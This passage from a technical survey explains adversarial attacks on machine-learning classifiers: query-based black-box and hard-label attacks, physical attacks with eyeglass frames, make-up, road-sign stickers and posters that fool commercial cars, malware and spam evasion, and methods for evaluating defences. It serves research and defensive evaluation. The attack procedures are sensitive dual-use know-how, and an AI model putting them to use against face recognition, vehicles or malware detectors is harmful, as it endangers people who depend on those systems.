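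2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

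The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The attack keeps every pixel's change at the maximum the budget allows, except where the pixel is clipped at black or white, because successful L∞ perturbations usually end up there. Squares work well because convolutional networks process small square patches, and a uniform block fills more of these patches than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 73 queries, compared with 401 for a version that scattered the same number of changed pixels and chose each sign separately.

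With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, the attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. On Inception v3, successful attacks took 197 queries on average, compared with 957 for Bandits, which estimates gradients and failed more often. On VGG-16, the median was one query, meaning that the random stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images, before any search.

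Square Attack can beat white-box attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. For example, PGD with 100 restarts and an L2 budget of 2.5 reduced accuracy to 36.0% on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for robustness. With the same budget, one run of Square Attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, reduced it to 2.4%.

### Attacks that use only the predicted class

Many deployed classifiers return only a label, without scores. Away from the decision boundary, small changes to the input don't change the label, so finite differences are zero. Attacks that use only the label are called decision-based or hard-label attacks. Lowd and Meek's early attack on spam filters used only "blocked" or "not blocked", but it relied on the filters being linear.

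Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which works on deep networks. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets "wrong" and makes it look more and more like the original:

1. For an untargeted attack, start from random noise that the classifier does not assign to the original's class. For a targeted attack, start from any image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
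3. If the classifier still gives a wrong class, take a small step towards the original. Keep the new image only if the class is still wrong.
4. Adjust the step sizes. If far fewer than half the sideways steps stay on the wrong side of the boundary, make them shorter. If half or more do, make them longer.
5. Repeat until the attack can no longer get closer to the original.

Step 4 uses one half because the boundary is nearly flat at close range, so a random step from a point on it has a roughly even chance of landing on either side.

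The Boundary Attack found surprisingly small perturbations for a method that uses so little information about the model. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was about a third smaller in L2 length than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings, and about 15% larger than DeepFool's. Its main drawback is the number of queries it needs, partly because the steps it rejects provide very little information.

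Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejected steps as well. Their attack also starts from a misclassified image, then repeats these steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Test the midpoint between the current image and the original. Keep the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeat until the remaining piece is very short.
2. **Estimate a direction.** From the boundary, make many small random moves u. Score each one +1 if the classifier gives a wrong class and −1 if it gives the right one, then average the moves multiplied by their scores.
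3. **Jump.** Move in the estimated direction, away from the boundary and into the wrong class. Shorten the jump if the result is not misclassified.
4. **Return.** Search along the line back to the original for the boundary, as in step 1.

In the three-input example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) lies on the boundary. Lowering x₁ slightly gives class 0 and raising it gives class 1, so the attacker learns which way to move x₁. Testing x₃ on its own gives the same pattern, even though x₁ has four times the weight. Random moves that change all three inputs together reveal the difference in weight, because x₁ decides the class more often than x₃ does. With enough random moves, the average points in nearly the same direction as the true gradient.

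This works only very close to the boundary, because elsewhere nearly all the scores would be the same. The random moves also have to be smaller when the input has more values. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that if the gradients are exact, the steps lead to a point where no small move along the boundary gets closer to the original, though that point may not be the closest overall.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump outperformed the Boundary Attack on several defended MNIST models when both had the same number of queries.

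Many newer attacks instead search for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction takes about ten queries for a precision of one part in a thousand. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them changes the predicted class, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the comparison takes two queries.

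Research in 2025 and 2026 has continued to reduce the number of queries that hard-label attacks need. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines transfer with queries by using surrogate models to guide the search. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) aims to estimate the gradient's signs with fewer queries. The targeted attack in *GuidedRay* (2026) uses no surrogate but needs at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

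### What rate limits and hidden scores achieve

A rate limit caps how many queries a user can make in a given time. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, it takes about 167 hours, or a week. The same calculation for published attacks gives very different delays:

| Attack | Output used | Goal | Success rate | Queries | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
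| Surrogate for Google-hosted digit classifier (2016) | Label | Untargeted | 88.94% | 800 in total | 13 hours |
| ZOO (2017) | All scores | Untargeted | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 per image | 267 days |
| NES (2018) | All scores | Targeted | 99.2% | Median 11,550 | 8 days |
| NES variant (2018) | Top label and its score | Targeted | 93.6% | Median 49,624 | 34 days |
| NES variant (2018) | Label | Targeted | 90% | Median 2.7 million | 5 years |
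| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Untargeted | 99.7% | Median 24 | 24 minutes |

Every row except the first is for Inception v3. ZOO looks for a small L2 change, while the NES attacks and Square Attack have an L∞ budget of 0.05, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. But it shows how much the protection from a rate limit varies. OWASP says black-box evasion typically takes thousands of queries. That figure is far too high for an untargeted attack on an undefended image classifier that returns scores, and much too low for some targeted attacks that use only labels.

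The rate limit also has to be strict. In 2019, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. A limit of one query a minute might suit a service that people use by hand, but not a fraud detector that has to check every payment. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so OWASP suggests adding a cap on total use.

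A rate limit that doesn't stop an attack still gives the defender time to notice it. Most query-based attacks send long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) develops a detector for such series and notes that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries. OWASP recommends comparing each input with the same user's earlier inputs over a longer period, since attackers can hide their queries among unrelated requests.

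Hiding confidence scores makes each query less useful to an attacker. The three NES rows are the clearest evidence, because the attacks had the same target network and purpose and differed only in what the attacker could see. Reducing the output to the top label and its score raised the median number of queries about fourfold. Removing the score too raised it to more than 200 times the original figure, though that result comes from only 100 images.

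Rounding the scores can have a similar effect. In the three-input example, the probability of class 1 is about 0.5987. With h = 0.0001, the finite-difference test moves it by only about 0.00005 either way. If the classifier rounds its output to two decimals, both queries return 0.60 and the estimated gradient is zero. A larger h avoids this but makes the estimate less precise.

Attackers can also estimate a hidden score. In the label-only version of their attack, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still chose the target class. The count rises as the image moves deeper into that class, so attackers can use it in place of the probability. This takes many queries, but decision-based attacks have become more efficient since 2018, so the 200-fold increase probably overstates the protection today. OWASP compares hiding scores to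 gradient masking and warns against relying on it alone. Some users, such as doctors, also need to know how confident a classifier is.

Neither control stops a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on the surrogate, where they can see every score and compute as many gradients as they like. The target receives only the finished adversarial example, so there is no series of queries to slow down or detect. A rate limit helps only if the attacker has to train the surrogate on the target's own labels, as in the first row of the table, and can't download a similar model or train one on public data.

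The attacker doesn't know whether an example will work until they use it. How much this hinders them depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. At the 18% success rate of the targeted attack on Clarifai, an attacker who can submit five different images has about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, if the attempts are independent.

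## Evasion when the attacker cannot set every input value

An attacker who uploads an image file can choose the value of every pixel, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign can't, because distance, light and the camera also affect the pixels that reach the classifier. Malware authors can rewrite any byte of their file, but the program still has to run, and spammers have to leave a message that people can read. To attack under such restrictions, researchers search only over what the attacker controls and compute the loss on what the classifier will receive.

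### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio photographed printed adversarial images with a phone held nearly square to the page and found that the photos could still fool a classifier. But a perturbation computed for one exact image often stops working when the angle or the light changes.

Take the three-input classifier again, and suppose that the light multiplies all three inputs by a factor k between 0.8 and 1.2. The score becomes

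s = k(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃) − 0.6

The unaltered input, (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), stays in class 1 throughout this range. In normal light, where k = 1, an L∞ perturbation of 0.115 is just enough to flip the prediction to class 0. At k = 1.2, the same perturbation gives a score of about 0.12, so the prediction returns to class 1. An attack that works at every light level in the range has to bring the bracketed term below 0.5, which takes a perturbation of about 0.143.

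Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to find such perturbations, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of conditions and optimises one altered image x′ for all of them together:

maximise E[log P(t | r(x′))] − λ · E[d(r(x′), r(x))]

Here r is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise, and E is the average over these transformations. P is the probability of the target class t. The distance d measures how different the two images look after the transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and changes the image using the average gradient.

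The method also works for solid objects, where the attacker controls only the surface colours. For a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can use the gradient with respect to the pixels to calculate the gradient with respect to the surface colours.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes. Inception v3 classified the images as the target class 96.4% of the time on average, over 1,000 random transformations per image. For 200 simulated objects seen from random viewpoints, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for a few objects.

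"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" also reports tests of two 3D-printed objects, a turtle coloured to be classified as a rifle and a baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso. Each was photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It correctly classified copies without the adversarial colouring every time. These white-box results show that robust physical examples exist, but with only two objects they are weak evidence of how often an attacker could make one for a given target.

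### Eyeglass frames and make-up

An attacker can fool a face recognition system by wearing eyeglass frames with a perturbation printed on them. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first tried this in 2016, with frames that cost about $0.22 each to print on glossy paper. Their 2019 paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, presents frames that were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier versions.

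Subtle perturbations are hard to preserve in print. When the researchers let the attack change the whole face in a digital image, it needed to shift each pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels on average. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such small changes. They therefore restricted the attack to the frames, about 6% of the image, and allowed large changes there. They optimised one pattern over many photographs of the wearer and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer could not reproduce.

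Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks whose weights they knew, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. In five of the six attempts to avoid recognition, the network failed to identify the wearer in at least 97% of the photographs. The sixth attempt was against the 10-person network, and its wearer was the only one of the three who had worn glasses in that network's training photographs. Normal-sized frames never fooled the network in this attempt, but larger ones did in 80% of photographs.

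Impersonating a randomly chosen person was harder. Four of the six attempts succeeded in about 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. Many real systems accept a match only above a confidence threshold. With such a threshold, the two weakest attempts never succeeded, and the two at 88% fell to 48% and 75%. Every photograph showed the wearer with a neutral expression, at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows. A camera at an office door might operate in similar conditions, but a street camera would not.

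Attackers can also use make-up to evade face recognition. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested natural-looking adversarial make-up with two cameras and a face recognition system that the attackers could not inspect. The system recognised participants in 47.57% of video frames without make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 1.22% with the adversarial make-up. The random make-up is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that any make-up would have worked as well.

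### Stickers on road signs

Road signs are a harder target than an indoor face camera because a car sees them from changing distances and angles, in any weather. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, extended the averaging idea to stickers on an existing sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), minimises

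λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + E[L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the attack can't alter the rest of the sign or the background. N penalises colours that are hard to print. The last term is the average loss for the target class t over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match each picture. Some of these pictures are real photographs taken in different conditions, because simulated changes may miss physical effects.

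To decide where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then placed a mask over those areas, shaped it so that people would take it for graffiti or abstract art, and ran the attack again.

They attacked two classifiers they had built, one for 17 common American signs and one for German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. They tried to make each classifier classify a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the driving tests, they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

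| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.67% | None reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared several misclassifications of traffic signs and found that getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign was the hardest, probably because the two look so different.

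In other respects, the test favoured the attackers. They knew the classifiers' weights, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had in the pictures used to design the stickers. With partly random cropping, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the intended speed limit about 70% of the time and the German one 60%. The American classifier still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%.

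A car also has to find a sign before classifying it. Most driving systems do both with an object detector, a model that locates objects in a full camera image and assigns a class to each. Both *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cite experiments in which the altered signs failed to fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted RP₂ to attack a detector called YOLO, so detectors could be fooled too, but the success rates in the table don't apply to detectors.

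### Patches that work in any scene

The stickers above are designed for one kind of sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker that an attacker can put next to any object. They replaced part of an image with a patch and optimised the patch over random images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that the classifier would report the target class whatever else was in the picture.

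In the best-known demonstration by Brown and colleagues, the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues think this is because the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object.

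An attacker can design a patch without knowing anything about the scene and publish it for others to print. But the patch has to be much larger than a perturbation made for one image. When Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a commercial phone app they had not designed it for, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to report a successful attack on a car maker's own system, using printed signs and no access to the model. That experiment and the few that followed each tested a single model of car. Other tests were less realistic. For example, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used signs printed on A4 paper, which are much smaller than real ones.

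Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models, past altered signs on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather. They used RP₂ and two other attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in earlier research. All three were hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from recognising a real sign. They prepared each attack on two surrogate detectors and tried it on every car that could read the sign in question. This gave 30 combinations, and they tested each with three drives.

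Two of the 30 combinations fooled a car on all three drives, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the same car, and no attack hid a speed limit sign from any car.

Part of the drop comes from how the cars use their detectors. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for only one second. When the researchers then hid the sign for a minute and drove past the spot, the car still acted as if it were there. One correct reading is therefore enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once.

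Suppose the car has m chances to memorise a sign as it approaches, and the attack works with probability p each time, independently. Then

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability pᵐ;
- an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If an attack has a 0.5 probability of fooling the classifier on each video frame, independently of the other frames, then over five frames an attacker who must fool it on every frame succeeds about 3% of the time, and one who needs only a single frame succeeds about 97% of the time. Researchers who average over frames would report 50% for both attacks.

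Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to re-estimate the three hiding attacks, based on outdoor measurements of printed stop signs:

| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

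The transfer figures for a whole approach are close to the low success rate on real cars, but memory can't fully explain that rate. The only car that was fooled did remember signs, and the attacks never worked on the one car that didn't. The formula treats the chances of success at different distances as independent, but an attack that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15, so the formula probably makes hiding attacks look weaker than they are. The makers' unknown detectors may also differ from the surrogates in ways that matter more. With four cars and three drives per combination, the experiment can't separate these causes.

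Appearing attacks have done far better on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or advertising to people but like traffic signs to a detector. It tested 60-centimetre posters on two production cars from leading brands, on a sunny afternoon, with ten drives for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of the drives.

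The result fits the prediction that memory helps this kind of attack, but the cars and the method differed from those in the earlier study, so memory may not account for the gap. Ma and colleagues also tested their fake stop sign on their own detector, where it worked in 85.4% of frames on sunny days but only 47.8% at night. In a simulator, it made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while three older posters never did, because the detector recognised those only at close range. So car makers can't infer from the low success rate for hiding signs that phantom signs will rarely work.

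### Files and network traffic that still have to work

A malware detector usually classifies a list of features φ(z) computed from a file z, such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. A gradient attack on the detector produces a new list x′ that the detector would classify as benign, but the attacker also needs a file z′ that has those features, so that φ(z′) = x′, and still does its damage. This is easy for an image, because the list of pixel values is practically the file, but for a program such a file may not exist.

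The attacker can instead search over edits to the file that leave its behaviour unchanged. After each edit, they compute the new file's features and check the detector's output. Adding material is generally safer than removing it, which is why Biggio and colleagues only let their attacker add keywords to PDF files. In an app, the attacker could copy in code from a harmless program and make sure it never runs.

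Such edits have side effects. Suppose a linear detector flags every app with a score above zero, and a piece of malware scores 0.3. Adding a function call that is common in harmless apps and has a weight of −0.4 would, by itself, lower the score to −0.1. To work, the call also needs a library that adds 0.1 and a permission that adds 0.15, so the real file scores 0.15 and the detector still flags it. A second harmless call that uses the same library and permission, also with a weight of −0.4, would lower the score to −0.25. An attacker therefore has to choose edits by their total effect, and a tester who changes only the feature list may report an evasion that nobody could carry out.

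Network traffic has similar limits. Intruders can delay, pad or split the packets they send, but they can't choose the other computer's replies. The features also depend on each other. Ten packets totaling 5,000 bytes average 500 bytes each. To halve that average without sending less data, the intruder has to send 20 packets, which changes the packet count and perhaps the duration too. If the higher packet count raises the detector's suspicion score, it may offset the benefit of the smaller average.

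### Words that keep their meaning

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because there is no word a tiny step away from "free". A language classifier does represent each word as a list of numbers, though, so an attacker can still use gradients to choose a replacement. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers for word a, then replacing a with b changes the loss by roughly

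g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the lists for the two words. The attacker ranks possible replacements by this estimate, rejects those that spoil the meaning or grammar, and tries the best ones on the classifier. The last step is necessary because the distance between two words can be large, which makes the estimate unreliable. Hummel and colleagues trace this gradient-based approach to an attack called HotFlip, which changes characters as well as words, and cite later work that fooled classifiers built on the language model BERT.

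Synonyms alone got most spam past the filter built by Dalvi and colleagues, but their adversary knew the filter's weights. Edits chosen without reference to the model are a much weaker test. Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam in text messages, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. In a few spam messages, they replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", inserted extra spaces and added a polite closing phrase. The classifier still caught every message, and in most examples the spam probability changed only modestly. They rightly call this a controlled robustness check and not an attack. It is very little evidence of what would happen if a spammer searched for the best edits.

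### Tables with fixed and linked fields

Banks, insurers and employers often use tabular data to classify people, and an applicant can change only some of the fields. They may be able to move money between accounts, but they can't alter their date of birth or a repayment history held by someone else. Other fields depend on each other. For example, a bank calculates the debt-to-income ratio from the applicant's debt and income.

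These restrictions can make a large difference. In the three-input classifier, an attacker who can alter everything needs an L∞ budget of about 0.114 to flip the prediction for (0.5, 0.2, 0.4). If x₁ is fixed, they have to get the whole effect from the other two inputs, and the necessary budget rises to about 0.267. Now suppose that x₃ must also always be twice x₂, as it is in the original input. Then

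s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5(2x₂) − 0.6 = 2x₁ − 0.6

The effects of the two linked fields cancel out and the score stays at 0.4, so no attack can succeed at any budget. Testing without the restrictions would have suggested that a small change was enough to evade the model.

A realistic test should therefore fix the fields that the attacker can't alter, recalculate the ones that depend on others, and keep whole numbers and categories valid. For example, the census experiment by Rivas and Frank let the attacker change age as freely as weekly working hours, which most applicants couldn't do. A limit on the size of changes can also be too strict. If nobody checks a field that applicants fill in themselves, they can change it by a large amount as easily as by a small one.

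### When the change has to be invisible

A malware author needs a file that works and that the detector accepts. Nobody compares the file with an earlier version, so adding a megabyte of harmless code may be no riskier than changing one byte. Similarly, a spam message can look unusual to its reader as long as the reader can understand the offer. Both attackers are limited mainly by what they have to preserve, so a small perturbation budget would exclude many attacks that work.

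Visibility matters when a person sees the input and might step in. A guard beside a face scanner would probably question a passenger in a patterned mask, but not one in ordinary make-up. People are used to graffiti on road signs, so stickers there can be visible without arousing suspicion. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about their posters. Few (21%) took them for real signs, but only 41% thought such images were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find them odd even if they didn't recognise an attack.

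Brown and colleagues point out that many models run without anyone checking each input, and that someone who notices a patch may take it for art. They warn that defences against small changes may not stop large, local ones. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found this problem in face recognition. The researchers trained networks to resist small changes across the whole image, then attacked them with eyeglass frames. Even the most robust of these networks identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under the stronger attacks.

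## Measuring robustness, false passes and defences

The eyeglass test measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker alters each one within stated limits. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 unaltered images right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. A tester then runs PGD on those 950 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the classifier still gets 520 right. Its robust accuracy at that budget is 520 / 1,000, or 52%. The 50 images it misclassified from the start count as errors in both figures.

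The same experiment can also produce two different attack success rates. The attack fooled the classifier on 45% of the images it had originally classified correctly (430 of 950). Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define the rate over the whole test set and count the original mistakes as successes, which would give 48%. They also warn that a result at one budget may not hold at another, which is why many researchers plot robust accuracy against the budget.

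However carefully the tester works, 52% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The tester has an adversarial example for each of the 430 images, but for the other 520 knows only that PGD found none with these settings. Suppose a second attack leaves 540 images correctly classified, so it looks weaker, but it fools the classifier on 60 of the 520 that survived PGD. Only 460 images survive both attacks, and the bound falls to 46%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore recommends running several attacks and counting the best one for each image, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average.

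### Gradient masking

A classifier can score well on a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack was poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The attack may have had too few steps, or its code may contain a bug. In published defences, a common cause of false passes is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist.

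Rounding inputs can cause a false pass. Suppose the three-input classifier rounds each input to one decimal place before computing its score. A tiny change to the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) now has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. A tester using FGSM would therefore find no adversarial example at any budget. But an attacker can keep the rounding when computing the score and ignore it when computing the gradient, which gives the same gradient as without rounding. With ε = 0.16, FGSM then produces (0.34, 0.36, 0.24), which rounds to (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and scores −0.3, so the prediction flips. Rounding does protect this input a little, raising the smallest successful budget from about 0.114 to just over 0.15.

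Athalye and colleagues call this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They used it in a review of nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, accepted in 2018. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness, and seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

The defences masked gradients in three ways. Some contained steps with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, which changes only when the brightness crosses a multiple of 0.1. Other defences transformed the image at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. The attackers got around this by averaging gradients over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation. Two defences passed the image through a long chain of computations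 to "purify" it, which made the gradient vanish or explode.

| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

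The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust, probably because the network with the encoding had trained against an attack that barely worked.

Testers can often spot gradient masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues list these warning signs:

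- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could replace them entirely.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

In a recent case, a network that Zou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did far better than an ordinary one under PGD. Its advantage almost disappeared under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, where it scored 16.71% and the ordinary network 15.42%. The two tests may have used different budgets, but each compared the networks on equal terms. Adversarial images made against the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%.

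Zou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. The combined network was more accurate under every attack they tried, with 36.27% under the improved PGD compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. But their transfer results show one of the warning signs. PGD aimed directly at the combined network left it with 46.91% accuracy, while images prepared on a different adversarially trained network left it with 22.56%. An attacker with full access should not do worse than one without, so some of the combined network's apparent robustness probably comes from gradient masking too.

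### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, knowing how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no published defence faced such an attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although most had already faced adaptive attacks by their own developers.

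The developers of the defences had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. They spent most of their effort choosing a loss function for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The developers claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 when the method was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image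 at each step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

Other defences failed for more unusual reasons. One applied the exponential function and then the logarithm to its outputs. These cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradients unstable, and removing both functions let attacks succeed. Another defence estimated its scores from random samples, and the estimates varied so much that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

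Tramèr and colleagues conclude only that the original tests could not show that these defences worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. They also warn against relying on transfer attacks, which the developers of k-winners-take-all had treated as the strongest black-box test. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

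### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed minimum test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

1. **APGD with the cross-entropy loss.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is a form of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled. It then continues from the best point so far.
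2. **Targeted APGD with a different loss.** This aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. **Targeted FAB.** This white-box attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This is the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image that survives has been through about 1,900 iterations of the white-box attacks as well as the random search.

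The new loss in the targeted version deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look strong, namely that large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Its untargeted form is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.14 to practically zero. Scaling up a model's logits therefore doesn't shrink the gradient of DLR.

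Croce and Hein tested 49 models from recent papers whose outputs involved no randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the remaining model it came within 0.03 points of a test that had used 180 restarts. These are some of the results, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST:

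| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original paper | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra data, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Defence with the largest drop on CIFAR-10 | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Defence with the largest drop on MNIST | 98.86% | 64.25% | 0.00% |

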